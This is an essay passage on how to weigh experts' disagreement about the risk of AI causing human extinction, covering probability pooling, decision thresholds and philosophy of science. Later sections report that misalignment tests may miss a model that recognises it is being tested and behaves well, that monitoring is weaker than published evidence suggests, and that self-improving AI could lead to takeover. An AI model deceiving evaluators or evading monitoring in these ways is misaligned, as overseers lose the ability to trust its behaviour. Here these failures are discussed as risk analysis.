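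Hinton didn't explain how he made the adjustment, but we can estimate how much weight he gave to other people. If we use 50% as his own figure and the 5% median from the surveys of researchers as everyone else's, the geometric rule produces 19% when each gets half the weight, and 10% when Hinton gets a quarter. His adjusted figure is therefore consistent with giving his own judgement between a quarter and a half of the total weight. If he had counted himself as one researcher among thousands, he would have ended up at about 5%.

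Hinton can reasonably act on the adjusted figure, but the unadjusted one is more useful to anyone pooling estimates. If every expert adjusts towards their colleagues' views before answering, the answers will be more alike than the experts' own assessments, and the pool will count popular opinions several times. Surveys rarely tell respondents which figure to give.

Hinton doesn't claim much precision for either number. According to 凤凰网's *“AI教父”辛顿* (2026), a Chinese news report, he told the BBC in September 2026 that 10% seemed a fairly reasonable estimate of the chance that AI wipes out humanity, that it would be silly to say 1%, and that nobody knows how to calculate the chance. These statements are compatible because people can rule out some answers without having a method that picks one, just as most people know a bus weighs more than ten kilograms but couldn't calculate its weight.

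Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, objected that Hinton's number isn't based on science or research, and that it doesn't become scientific because a scientist says it. Hinton replied in October that he was not making a prediction and only wanted to convey that something extremely serious could happen. 凤凰网's *辛顿回怼黄仁勋* (2026) reports his analogy that nobody would get into a car with a 10% chance of rolling over. Huang is right that the figure isn't based on a calculation. But if Hinton means it as a warning, the difference between 10% and 20% matters far less than the difference between 10% and 0.01%.

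### Five tests for choosing between experts

People who can't judge the technical questions may prefer to trust one expert instead of averaging all the estimates. Alvin Goldman's *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001) describes five kinds of evidence a layperson can use to choose one: the experts' arguments, the number of other experts who agree with them, their credentials, their interests and their track records.

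Laypeople often can't tell whether an expert's argument is sound, but Goldman thinks they can sometimes see that one side answers the other's objections and gets no good answer in return. Yudkowsky and Soares, in *But experts don’t all agree about the risks!*, also tell readers to examine both sides' arguments, and believe that the quality of the arguments "mostly speaks for itself". This is more practical for AI than for particle physics, because many of the arguments need no mathematics. Comparing arguments helps readers rule out people who haven't thought about the subject, though a good debater may seem to win with a bad case. It doesn't help them choose between the best-informed people on each side, who in the 2023 collaboration could describe each other's arguments fairly accurately and still disagreed.

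Counting experts is even less helpful. Goldman points out that a guru's followers add nothing to the guru's testimony if they would repeat whatever the guru said. Agreement is evidence only to the extent that people reached it independently. Of the three researchers who shared the Turing Award for the work behind modern AI, two are very worried. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘We’re creating alien beings’* that Hinton has joined 400 scientists in calling for a global body to contain AI. Neither count shows how many of these people formed their own view, or how many would have signed an opposing statement.

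Credentials can identify people who know how AI works, but they can't settle the disagreement between Hinton, Bengio and LeCun, who all have about the best credentials in the field. Nobody is qualified in superintelligence, because no superintelligent system has ever existed to study. Credentials are more useful for judging particular statements. Marcus, for example, treats Jacob Coxon as well placed to report what people at OpenAI and Anthropic think, but considers other parts of his warning speculative or outside his expertise. Much reporting on AI risk would be better if it made the same distinction.

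Each side accuses the other of self-interest. According to Scribner's *Enough predictions* (2026), Huang called doom predictions "hurtful", and his company sells the chips AI depends on. In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, Ball describes the extinction story as something the AI industry has imposed on everyone else. If so, company leaders have a reason to exaggerate both the safety and the power of their products. A layperson can reasonably give less weight to anyone who sells AI or raises money by warning about it. But people without an obvious financial stake also disagree. Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers, while the Princeton academics Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think such warnings are far too confident.

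Goldman has the most confidence in track records. A layperson can't check an astronomer's calculations but can see whether a predicted eclipse happens. Predictions of AI catastrophe can't be checked this way until it is too late. Geoffrey Irving, a computer scientist who has worked on AI safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the UK's AI Security Institute, puts the chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone at about 50%. The title of Irving's *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions Until It's Too Late* (2026) is a fair summary of the problem. Forecasters do have track records on short-term questions, but in the largest tournament, those who were more accurate on such questions gave neither higher nor lower estimates of the risk than the others.

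Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that even an enormous number of short-term forecasts couldn't show who is right about rare events. They imagine a forecaster, F, who always knows an event's true probability. Another, G, is just as good except that G never gives a figure below 1%, even for a one-in-a-million event. G greatly exaggerates small risks, but these make up a tiny part of G's record. To be 95% sure that F will get the better score, we would need about a hundred million forecasts from each under one common scoring rule, and about a trillion under another.

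Those huge numbers depend on the assumption that F and G forecast *different* events, so that luck with the questions outweighs the difference between them. If they answered the same questions, all about events with a true probability below 1%, roughly a thousand questions would be enough under the first scoring rule. Organisers could run such a test, though it would be a lot of work. It still wouldn't show that someone good at forecasting rare floods or bank failures is any good at forecasting extinction, just as an excellent record on elections wouldn't be a reason to believe someone who said that aliens will land next year. Narayanan and Kapoor make this point too, and it is the more convincing of the two.

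For AI risk, Goldman's tests can rule out some people, mainly those who haven't encountered the arguments or who have a lot of money at stake, but the tests don't show which of the rest to trust.

### An outsider works through the arguments

Timothy Gowers, a mathematician and Fields medallist, tried to form an opinion in public. In July 2026 another medallist, Jacob Tsimerman, announced that he was moving from mathematical research to AI safety. He later asked Gowers to advise a new institute that would bring mathematicians into the field. Gowers agreed because he didn't know how worried he ought to be, though he was neither an expert nor greatly concerned. *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (Gowers, 2026) describes what he thought after reading more.

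Gowers admits that he had avoided the subject because he feared he might come to believe in, say, a 30% chance of extinction within five years, and would then have to do something about it. People can have a strong personal motive not to find an argument convincing, and Goldman's test of interests easily misses this kind of bias because no money is involved.

Gowers finds it useful to think of the arguments in layers. The bottom layer contains the objections that occur to people when they first hear about the problem, the next contains the usual replies, and the third contains replies to those. His own main objection used to be that an AI would need to have wants before it could want to kill us. The usual reply is that a chess program doesn't want anything in the human sense but still makes the moves that lead to a win. A sceptic can answer that winning at chess is a much narrower task than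 acting in the world, and so on. Gowers now places his old arguments in the bottom layer. He put them to Yudkowsky in a three-hour recorded conversation in January 2025. The recording was never released, and he suspects this was because his arguments didn't interest Yudkowsky.

Gowers's approach seems a good way for an outsider to use expert disagreement. He knew that many intelligent people disagreed with him and that he had thought about the question less than they had. He took this as a reason to study the question rather than adopt the average of their opinions. Readers can also use the layers as a rough check on their own confidence, since anyone who doesn't know the standard reply to their opinion probably shouldn't hold it very firmly.

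A weakness of this method is that the result may depend on what one reads. Gowers organised his essay around the book by Yudkowsky and Soares, and had first planned to write about a paper Tsimerman co-wrote. These writers are all very worried about AI risk. Someone who spent the same week reading LeCun, or Narayanan and Kapoor, would meet different replies. Gowers says he remains far too uncertain to argue for any particular position.

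### Are the numbers worth anything?

Narayanan and Kapoor think governments should not use these probabilities at all. They don't object to forecasts as academic work, or to help companies make private decisions. But they think a state that restricts what people may do has to justify itself to those people, and can't do so with a number that nobody can explain. They argue that a forecaster could persuade a sceptic only with past cases, a theory or personal judgement, and that all three fail for AI.

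Insurers estimate the risk of a car accident from past accidents among similar drivers. Choosing a different comparison group changes the estimate by perhaps 20%, which is not enough to ruin the business. To estimate the risk of human extinction from AI, people have used the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths as comparisons. Narayanan and Kapoor believe none of these shows whether anyone can build a superintelligence or lose control of it. The blogger titotal, in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, adds that extrapolating from deaths caused by AI so far would probably give a very low risk, but only for today's technology.

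Narayanan and Kapoor admit that no comparison is perfect and that how well one fits is a matter of degree. Still, the choice of comparison seems to matter a great deal here, since the two sides in the 2023 collaboration started from different precedents and reached very different estimates.

A good theory can make up for a lack of past cases. No asteroid large enough to cause a global catastrophe has hit the Earth in recorded history, but scientists have observed thousands of small impacts. They know how the frequency of impacts falls as the energy rises, so they can estimate how often large ones occur. They also use data from nuclear tests to estimate how much dust it would take to ruin agriculture. There is no comparable theory for AI. Some researchers have tried to predict how much computing power human-level AI will need by assuming that it needs about as much as the brain, but the assumption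 is weak and the prediction doesn't address loss of control. The formulas that break p(doom) into steps are arithmetically sound, but without a theory, someone still has to guess the probability of each step.

That leaves personal judgement, which Narayanan and Kapoor describe as "feelings dressed up as numbers". In the 2022 tournament, the middle half of the AI experts' estimates of extinction by 2100 ran from 0.25% to 12%. Three-quarters of superforecasters gave 1% or less. The written reasons were mostly speculation, such as the idea that an AI might accidentally kill everyone by cooling the planet to make its computers run faster. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, calls p(doom) "a hunch with a percent sign" and thinks pooling estimates only turns many baseless numbers into one.

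Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the hunches are too high, because people who believe AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who fear extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. They acknowledge in a footnote that there are reasons why forecasters might guess too low. They leave these reasons aside because the people who want restrictions rely on high estimates and so have to defend them.

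Much of this is persuasive. The estimates are guesses, and a government that presents 5% as a scientific finding would mislead the public. But the argument from selection works only against pooled surveys, not against the reasons a particular worried person gives. A guess from someone who has studied a subject for years may also contain some information, as the experts' short-term forecasts in the tournament did.

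### What a decision implies

The usual reply to Narayanan and Kapoor is that governments have to act on some view of the risk whether or not they write it down. Suppose a measure costs a certain share of everything that a catastrophe would destroy, and removes some fraction of the risk. It is worth taking if

risk × fraction removed > cost

or, in other words, if the risk is greater than the cost divided by the fraction removed. The three measures below have invented costs and effects.

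| Measure | Cost | Risk removed | Worth it if the risk is above | If the risk is 0.1% | If the risk is 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety tests | 0.001% | a tenth | 0.01% | Yes | Yes |
| A pause of several years | 0.2% | a fifth | 1% | No | Yes |
| Giving up advanced AI | 20% | all of it | 20% | No | No |

Risk estimates of 0.1% and 10% differ by a factor of 100, but they justify the same decision about two of these measures. Only the decision about the pause depends on which estimate is right. The choice of pooling rule also matters less than it seemed. For the five experts at the start of this section, the three rules gave 23%, 5% and 4%, all of which would justify the pause. The choice of rule changes only the decision about giving up advanced AI, which the mean alone would justify.

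A government that accepts the table's costs and effects but rejects the pause is still making an estimate, because it is acting as though the risk were below 1%. That figure is only an upper limit, though, and officials might have another reason for rejecting the pause. They may think it wrong to impose such costs on people without evidence those people could accept. This is close to Narayanan and Kapoor's position, which is more about the legitimate use of power than about probability.

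The result also depends on what is counted in the loss. Some people include all the generations that would never be born. If that makes the loss a thousand times greater and the costs stay the same, every threshold in the table falls by the same factor, and even a 0.1% risk justifies giving up advanced AI. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this with Pascal's wager, the argument that a tiny chance of an infinite reward should outweigh everything else. Two ministers who agree about the risk could reach opposite decisions because they value future people differently.

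For disasters short of extinction, it also matters how bad things would get. Taleb, Richman and colleagues (2023), in *The Probability Conflation*, criticize forecasting tournaments for asking only whether losses will pass some threshold. If *K* is the threshold and *P*(*x*) is the probability that losses exceed *x*, the expected loss from events beyond the threshold is

*K* × *P*(*K*) + ∫ *P*(*x*) d*x*, with the integral running from *K* upwards

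The integral covers the losses beyond the threshold, and in wars and pandemics it can be much larger than the first part. For example, two experts might both give a 5% chance that AI kills more than a tenth of humanity. If one expects such a catastrophe to kill about a tenth and the other expects it to kill everyone, their expected death tolls differ by a factor of ten. Estimates of the probability of extinction don't have this problem, because the death toll can't exceed the number of people alive.

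A government most needs to know how much a measure would change the risk, which p(doom) doesn't measure. A reader made this point in a comment under Narayanan and Kapoor's essay. If astronomers found a large asteroid heading for Earth, people would probably try to deflect it. The chance of a disaster might then be close to zero, but only because of that effort, so it would be a mistake to cancel the effort because the risk was low. Similarly, an expert may give a low p(doom) because they expect governments to act.

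Gowers, following Tsimerman, starts from a possible reduction in the risk of extinction. If mathematicians could reduce the probability by 0.1 percentage points, the expected number of lives saved would be over eight million, whether the risk fell from 50% to 49.9% or from 5% to 4.9%. But this would make no sense to someone who thinks the risk is only 0.01%, since it could not then fall by 0.1 percentage points, and the 0.1 figure is itself a guess.

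### Ranges instead of single numbers

People who feel unable to give one probability can give a range, which philosophers call an *imprecise* probability. Someone who puts the risk between 0.1% and 10% can still use the table above. Every probability in that range supports the safety tests and counts against giving up advanced AI. The top of the range supports the pause but the bottom doesn't, so they need a further principle to decide. A cautious person would act on the top of the range and support the pause. Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden of proof on whoever wants restrictions, so they would presumably oppose it.

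Lohn proposes a more detailed alternative to a single probability. In Lohn's example, we have seen only three sides of a six-sided die, one with a star and two blank. Lohn distinguishes three measures of how likely the next roll is to show a star. We know that at least one of the six sides has a star, so our *Belief* in a star is 1/6. Up to four sides could have one, so its *Plausibility* is 4/6. If we had to name a single probability, we might say 1/3, because one of the three sides we have seen has a star. The gap between Belief and Plausibility comes from ignorance and would disappear if we saw the other sides.

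An expert who puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at 25% might have a lot of evidence, a quarter of which points to catastrophe. In that case, Belief and Plausibility are both 25%. Or they might have almost no evidence, with 0.1% of the weight for catastrophe, 0.3% against it and 99.6% unknown. The probability is still 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.3), or 25%, but Belief is only 0.1% and Plausibility is 99.7%. Lohn shows that the sceptics and the concerned group in the 2023 collaboration could have had the same Belief in catastrophe, although their initial probabilities were 250 times apart. They would then have disagreed only about the evidence against catastrophe and how much is unknown.

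Nobody has yet asked experts for these figures, so this is only a possibility. Lohn recommends that, besides the usual question, policymakers ask how strong the evidence is that an event will happen and how strong the evidence is that it won't. These questions seem worth asking because experts would have to give their reasons. The answers would still be subjective, as Lohn accepts, and a high Plausibility can be alarming without telling us much, because almost anything, including Narayanan and Kapoor's alien landing, is plausible in this sense if we know little enough about it.

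Narayanan and Kapoor advise governments to choose policies that suit a range of estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible. They also say that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk. A reader commenting on their essay asked whether uncertainty also weakens the case against restrictions. If nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to see how anyone can be confident that restrictions would raise it. A policy meant to suit the whole range of estimates should also work if the risk turns out to be high.

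## The argument that disagreement shows immaturity

Whatever the true risk is, the experts' failure to agree on it may be evidence about the field itself. Yudkowsky and Soares think it is. *But experts don’t all agree about the risks!*, a page in the online supplement to their book, begins: "Lack of expert consensus is a sign of an immature technical field." Their argument goes like this:

1. Experts in a mature technical field don't disagree this much about how a machine works.
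2. AI experts do. Hinton and Bengio warn about superintelligence, while LeCun and Andrew Ng, another well-known AI researcher, reject the warnings.
3. AI is therefore an immature field.
4. Immaturity usually means safety, because people can't build anything very dangerous until they understand it. Physicists who were still arguing about the basic properties of matter were nowhere near an atomic bomb.
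5. AI is an exception, because companies make it more powerful every year without understanding its inner workings.
6. The disagreement among AI experts should therefore worry us.

AI is an exception because of how companies make it. Engineers write a training procedure, which adjusts billions of numbers until the model performs well. Nobody can tell from the numbers exactly why the model does what it does. Yudkowsky and Soares call this "growing" an AI, and ask readers to imagine physicists who could grow nuclear bombs in the same way. In their example, two-thirds of the most decorated physicists warn that the bombs might spread radiation and kill distant civilians, while the other third call this ridiculous, a disagreement that few people would find comforting.

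The comparison is a little unfair to the sceptics. The physicists in it who dismiss the danger give no reasons, and Yudkowsky and Soares describe real AI sceptics in much the same way. But the sceptics in the 2023 adversarial collaboration gave detailed reasons, such as the difficulty of acting in the physical world.

Yudkowsky and Soares accept that disagreement "doesn't establish the book's thesis" that superhuman AI would kill everyone. They say only that disagreement fits an early, alchemy-like field better than a mature one, and that it isn't evidence that things are fine.

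The argument from disagreement to danger has three steps: disagreement implies immaturity, immaturity implies poor prediction, and poor prediction implies danger. Any of these steps can fail. People with little theory can sometimes predict well, as Babylonian astronomers did when they predicted eclipses without knowing what the planets were. And being unable to predict something, such as which songs will be hits, doesn't always put people in danger.

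### What the disagreement is evidence for

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating beliefs on new evidence, shows how far disagreement should move someone towards thinking that a field is immature:

odds of immaturity afterwards = odds before × P(disagreement if immature) / P(disagreement if mature)

Suppose disagreement this wide has a probability of 0.9 in an immature field and 0.3 in a mature one. Someone who starts with even odds that the field is immature should multiply them by 0.9 / 0.3, which gives odds of three to one, or a probability of 75%.

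Both probabilities are invented, and the 0.3 matters more. If experts in mature fields disagreed this widely 80% of the time when asked about an unprecedented event, the ratio would be 0.9 / 0.8, and a 50% probability that the field is immature would rise to only 53%. The inference therefore depends on how often experts in mature fields disagree this widely about comparable questions.

The same rule applies to danger. In this example, also with invented numbers, disagreement is equally likely whether AI is dangerous or safe:

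| What the experts do | Probability if AI is dangerous | Probability if AI is safe | Chance of danger afterwards, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agree that it is dangerous | 0.3 | 0.1 | 75% |
| Disagree | 0.6 | 0.6 | 50% |
| Agree that it is safe | 0.1 | 0.3 | 25% |

Yudkowsky and Soares are right that a lack of consensus doesn't show that things are fine, but in this example it isn't evidence of danger either. It is bad news only for someone who had expected the experts to agree that AI is safe.

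They could reply that the two probabilities aren't equal, because an immature field is more likely to cause a catastrophe. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 20% if the field is immature and 5% if it is mature. With even odds of immaturity, the overall risk is 12.5%. After the disagreement raises the chance of immaturity to 75%, the risk is

0.75 × 20% + 0.25 × 5% = 16.25%

Evidence that triples the odds of immaturity therefore adds less than four percentage points to the risk. If immaturity meant lower risk, as Yudkowsky and Soares say it usually does, the 20% and the 5% would be swapped, and the same disagreement would reduce the risk to 8.75%. The conclusion depends almost entirely on the claim that AI is an exception, and experts' disagreement is not evidence for that claim.

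### Kuhn and his critics

The idea that mature sciences have a consensus owes a lot to Thomas Kuhn, a historian and philosopher of science. In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), Kuhn argued that scientists normally work within a *paradigm*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Kuhn* explains that a paradigm supplies scientists with puzzles to solve. In the narrower sense of the word, a paradigm is a piece of work that others imitate, such as Newton's *Principia*. Before a science has its first paradigm, rival schools use different methods and theories, and each collects the facts it considers relevant. The science matures when one school eventually wins.

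When Kuhn describes immature science as lacking consensus, he means consensus about what good work looks like. Scientists can have that without agreeing about the future, so disagreement about the future doesn't by itself make a field immature in his sense. Most machine-learning researchers train neural networks in broadly similar ways and compare the results on the same tests, so that part of AI looks fairly mature by Kuhn's standard. The study of catastrophic risk looks much more like pre-paradigm science, since the two sides in the 2023 collaboration couldn't agree on how far to trust a long theoretical argument.

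The word "mature" can also change meaning during the argument. Disagreement does show immaturity if a mature field is one whose members agree, but a field that is immature in this sense may still predict well. If a mature field is instead one that predicts reliably, then an immature field does predict poorly, but disagreement alone doesn't show that a field is immature.

Philosophers don't agree on whether any scientific revolution has strictly fitted Kuhn's account, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Revolutions*. The philosopher of science Larry Laudan thought that earlier writers had explained either agreement or disagreement and neglected the other. According to Lugg's *An Alternative to the Traditional Model?*, Laudan's *Science and Values* (1984) tries to explain both with one theory of rationality.

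Laudan argues that people can debate the aims of science rationally, for example by showing that nobody could ever achieve a particular aim. He rejects a common picture in which scientists settle disputes about facts by appealing to shared methods, and disputes about methods by appealing to shared aims, but have nothing further to appeal to if they disagree about aims. In *Review of Larry Laudan, Science and Values* (1986), Patrick Suppes found Laudan's criticisms of Kuhn sensible. If Laudan is right, disagreement about methods is a normal part of science, and people can sometimes resolve it without one school defeating the others.

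Miriam Solomon goes further, arguing in *Social Empiricism* (2001) that science doesn't need to aim at consensus at all. *Dissensus in science as a fact and as a norm* (2013) describes the traditional view that lasting disagreement is either a rare accident or a stage that is bound to end. Solomon argues instead that if each of several theories explains some results that its rivals can't, a scientific community does better when its members divide their effort between them. Consensus is appropriate only when one theory has all the successes. Solomon also wants other influences on scientists, such as funding and ambition, to be spread fairly evenly between the theories, so that scientists don't favour one for bad reasons.

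Both sides of the AI debate have made correct predictions. Worried forecasters expected the rapid progress of the last two years, and people on the other side expected AI to have little effect on employment by now. By Solomon's standard, some disagreement may therefore be healthy. But this standard works best for theories that have already explained some observations, and nobody has observed a superintelligence. The other influences are also far from even, since AI companies have much more money than their critics, and many safety researchers know each other socially.

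### Alchemy

AI researchers compared their own field to alchemy years before Yudkowsky and Soares did. In December 2017, the Google researcher Ali Rahimi accepted an award at NIPS (the conference now called NeurIPS) for an influential older paper he had written with Ben Recht. Synced (2017) reports that he said in his speech that "machine learning has become alchemy". Windows on Theory's *Looking for car keys under the streetlight* (2018) explains that he meant researchers relied more and more on tricks that worked well but that they understood very poorly. Alchemists also made useful discoveries this way. The post draws a similar comparison with cryptography before it gained a theory in the 20th century.

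The forum post *NIPS 2017 videos (if anybody is interested)* (2017) quotes a more technical complaint from Rahimi, that researchers were "applying brittle optimization techniques to loss surfaces we don't understand". A loss surface describes how a model's error changes as its internal numbers change, and training is a search for a low point on it. By "brittle", Rahimi meant that the search methods could easily fail.

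Rahimi thought AI had become too important to society for people to develop it like this. According to *Google AI Expert*, he and several colleagues later proposed that researchers remove the parts of a new algorithm one at a time to see whether it still works, and run basic sanity tests on its results. If researchers still needed such modest suggestions in 2018, the field was probably not very mature.

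In *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*, LeCun called the charge of alchemy insulting and wrong. He argued that engineers have nearly always built things before anyone had a theory of them. The telescope came before optics, the steam engine before thermodynamics and the airplane before aerodynamics. He thought theorists prefer simple problems and take up a complicated one only when it has become useful. He therefore compared criticizing machine learning for its lack of theory to criticizing James Watt, who improved the steam engine, for not being Sadi Carnot, who later helped to explain it.

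LeCun also thought Rahimi's attitude was dangerous. By his account, machine-learning researchers had once abandoned neural networks for more than ten years, even though the networks worked well, because nobody could prove that training them would succeed and other methods had better theoretical guarantees. If he is right, a broad consensus held the field back, and that consensus rested on the kind of theoretical rigour that people associate with mature sciences.

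LeCun agreed with Rahimi that theory had not caught up with practice and that the field needed to understand its methods better. When researchers on both sides of an argument say they don't understand their own methods, that is much better evidence of immaturity than different estimates of the probability of doom. Their exchange is nine years old, though, and neither of them was discussing human extinction.

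LeCun's examples also count against the idea that an immature field is usually a safe one. If people often build powerful machines before they understand them, AI is less unusual than Yudkowsky and Soares suggest, and the atomic bomb is more unusual. But humanity survived every invention on LeCun's list. When an early steam engine exploded, it killed the people nearby and engineers could learn from the accident, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares fear an AI failure that nobody would survive to learn from.

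### Poor prediction and danger

An immature field can still predict some things well. AI developers can often forecast how much a language model's average error will fall when they train it with more data and computing power, although they have no agreed theory of why. They are much worse at predicting what the model will be able to do or how it will misbehave. Vincent Conitzer, a computer scientist who studies game theory, points out in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026) that leading models have shown several new kinds of safety failure in the last two years, and he is not sure that anyone clearly anticipated them. Researchers' methods used to work less well than they had hoped, but more recently some have worked much better than they expected.

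Doubts about the field's ability to predict should make both low and high estimates of catastrophic risk less extreme. Suppose a sceptic's theory implies a 0.01% risk of catastrophe, and a worried researcher's theory implies 99%. Each then decides there is a one-in-five chance that their theory is worthless, in which case they would put the risk at 10%. The sceptic's estimate rises to about 2%, and the worried researcher's falls to about 81%. The sceptic's 200-fold increase could easily change their view of which precautions are worth taking. But someone who is almost certain of catastrophe can't appeal to the field's immaturity without explaining why their own prediction is exempt.

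Some outcomes are easy to predict even when the details aren't. A person who has no idea which numbers will win a lottery can still be nearly sure that their own ticket will lose. Whether the outcome of AI is predictable in this way depends on the arguments about what goals AI will have, and the amount of disagreement among experts can't settle that.

### Disagreement about machines and about the future

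The most important objection is that experts may agree about how AI works but disagree about what people will do with it. Physicists understand hydrogen bombs very well, but that doesn't tell them how likely a nuclear war is. Yudkowsky and Soares contrast AI with the Manhattan Project, and say that nearly all of the project's scientists would have agreed that a global thermonuclear war could be catastrophic. But those scientists would have been agreeing about what would happen if there were such a war, whereas a p(doom) usually also includes the chance that people build dangerous AI and put it in a position to do harm.

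Much of the disagreement about AI seems to be of this kind. *AI 2027* and *AI as Normal Technology*, for example, largely agree about today's AI but disagree about how soon far more capable AI will arrive and whether society could contain it. Questions about how quickly companies will adopt AI, or whether governments will intervene after a smaller disaster, belong at least as much to economics and politics as to computer science, so disagreement about them is not a sign that computer science is immature.

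But some of the disagreement is about the machines themselves. Field's respondents differed over whether future AIs will have drives of their own, and the two sides in the 2023 collaboration disagreed about what would motivate an AI. In a mature science of AI, researchers could presumably tell which training methods produce an AI that resists correction. The objection therefore weakens the inference from disagreement to immaturity but doesn't refute it.

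A single p(doom) mixes the technical and the social questions. It is more useful to look directly at what the field can do.

### Tests that may not detect misalignment

If AI safety were a mature field, researchers would have reliable ways to find out whether a model is misaligned. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that the company's models are very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that the company doesn't know about. It bases this on experience with earlier models and with adversarially designed training, a review of how Anthropic trained the current models, and tests of their behaviour. Anthropic still raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

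METR reviewed this part of the report in October 2026. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Some examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

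The review was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have blocked its publication, but did not remove anything.

A test that might miss misalignment is much less reassuring when a model passes it. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model is severely misaligned, and that a well-aligned model always passes. If the test catches 90% of misaligned models, a pass lowers the chance of misalignment to

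(0.1 × 0.1) / (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 1) = 1.1%

If the test catches only 30% of misaligned models, a model that passes still has a 7.2% chance of being misaligned. Nobody knows the true detection rate, partly because a misaligned model might recognize the test and behave well. METR (2026) raised this problem in March 2026 about Anthropic's assessment of an earlier model, and Anthropic lists it among the limitations of its August report.

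Experts can agree about a risk without having a good way to measure it. Anthropic and METR both thought the risk was low, so a survey would have recorded agreement. But METR based its judgement mainly on the limits of the models' abilities, and those limits will stop being reassuring as the models improve. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that these abilities are also becoming harder to assess.

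METR had a similar problem in another investigation, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine it. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so outside scientists can't try to interpret it better.

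In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Ajeya Cotra of METR calls the science of loss-of-control risk "to put it generously, nascent" (Cotra 2026). Companies report how their models score on alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training has merely taught the models to do well on those tests. Most of the companies' safety claims are too vague to verify or disprove. Cotra therefore wants outside investigators to produce and publish much more evidence before anyone tries to certify that a company is safe.

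Cotra has a stake in this, because METR carries out such investigations. But Anthropic's own list of limitations supports much of what Cotra says, and a field can hardly make reliable predictions if its claims are too vague to be proven wrong.

### No agreed picture of self-improving AI

Researchers also lack a shared way to think about *recursive self-improvement*, in which an AI designs a better AI, which then designs an even better one. In October 2026 Conitzer attended an event run by the AI safety nonprofit FAR.AI and joined a working group that had to decide when it would make sense to start this process. One member refused to take part because he couldn't imagine any reasonable set of conditions. The others listed very different conditions in a spreadsheet. Some wanted better cybersecurity first, and others wanted a deep understanding of how to align more advanced AI. One condition,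 which Conitzer doesn't think was a joke, was that the AI should not take over most of the universe with space probes.

The group first had trouble with the definition. AI already does some of the work of making new AI, so it wasn't clear whether the process counts as recursive self-improvement while people still approve each step or supply the computer chips. Conitzer thinks the deeper problem was that people imagined different outcomes. If the process didn't simply fizzle out, they seemed to have one of three things in mind:

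- a much stronger version of today's AI, which proves theorems and hacks computers but mostly stays in the digital world
- an AI that runs factories and robots by itself, but still reasons in ways people can follow
- an AI whose way of understanding the world is beyond us, so that asking for our opinion would be like asking a dog whether to move to Japan or Turkey

Someone who expects the first outcome might be satisfied with better cybersecurity, which would do little about the third. Conitzer thinks an Anthropic essay on self-improvement describes something close to the first outcome, and finds hints of the third in Yudkowsky and Soares's story of an AI takeover. Conitzer doesn't know how anyone would show which outcome is more likely, or whether anybody has thought much about it.

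This partly supports the objection that experts are answering different questions. But a mature field would have agreed definitions and some way of deciding which outcomes are realistic. Conitzer describes only one working group, at an event where most people were already worried, so this account can't show what AI researchers in general think. It does show that people who are all worried can still lack a common framework.

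Conitzer also uses a simple game to show why the size of the risk matters. Two companies each decide whether to start the process. A company that starts it gains 1, but each start does expected damage *r* to both companies. If both start, each gets 1 − 2*r*. If only one starts, it gets 1 − *r* and the other gets −*r*. If neither starts, both get 0.

| Expected damage *r* | Both start (each gets) | One starts (starter, other) | Best choice for a selfish company |
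|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 0.5 | 0.75, −0.25 | Start |
| 3/4 | −0.5 | 0.25, −0.75 | Start |
| 3/2 | −2 | −0.5, −1.5 | Don't start |

When *r* is below 1/2, both companies gain if both go ahead. When it is between 1/2 and 1, each company does better by going ahead, whatever the other does, but if both go ahead, both end up worse off than if neither had. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and the companies would need an enforceable agreement to avoid it. When *r* is above 1, even a selfish company should stop on its own.

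The result changes again if a second process adds no danger, for example because self-improving AI either always ends humanity or never does. Each company then gets 1 − *r* if both start. With *r* at 3/2, a company should hold back if its rival does, but start if its rival starts, because holding back would then forgo the benefit without reducing the risk. Both could therefore start, though both would prefer that neither did. Conitzer suggests this might happen out of habit, because companies are so used to everyone pushing ahead with weaker AI that each expects the others to carry on.

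## How much experts disagree in mature fields

Wide disagreement is good evidence of immaturity only if experts in mature fields seldom disagree as widely. Sociologists have tried for decades to measure how much scientists agree. Physicists, climate scientists and specialists in nuclear war have also answered questions that divide their fields, and some of them disagree enormously even though nobody disputes the basic science.

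### Settled knowledge and new research

*The Hierarchy of the Sciences* (Cole, 1983) found that physicists and sociologists differ little in how much they agree about work at the *research frontier*, the new work that a field's researchers are still judging. Cole distinguished the frontier from a field's *core*, the theories and methods that nearly all its researchers accept as true and important. The paper used seven years of studies comparing the natural and social sciences to examine the common assumption that physicists agree with one another much more than sociologists do.

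According to Wikipedia's *Hard and soft science*, Cole found that social science textbooks relied on more recent work than natural science textbooks did. Physicists seem to have more settled knowledge to teach than social scientists do, even if they argue just as much about new papers.

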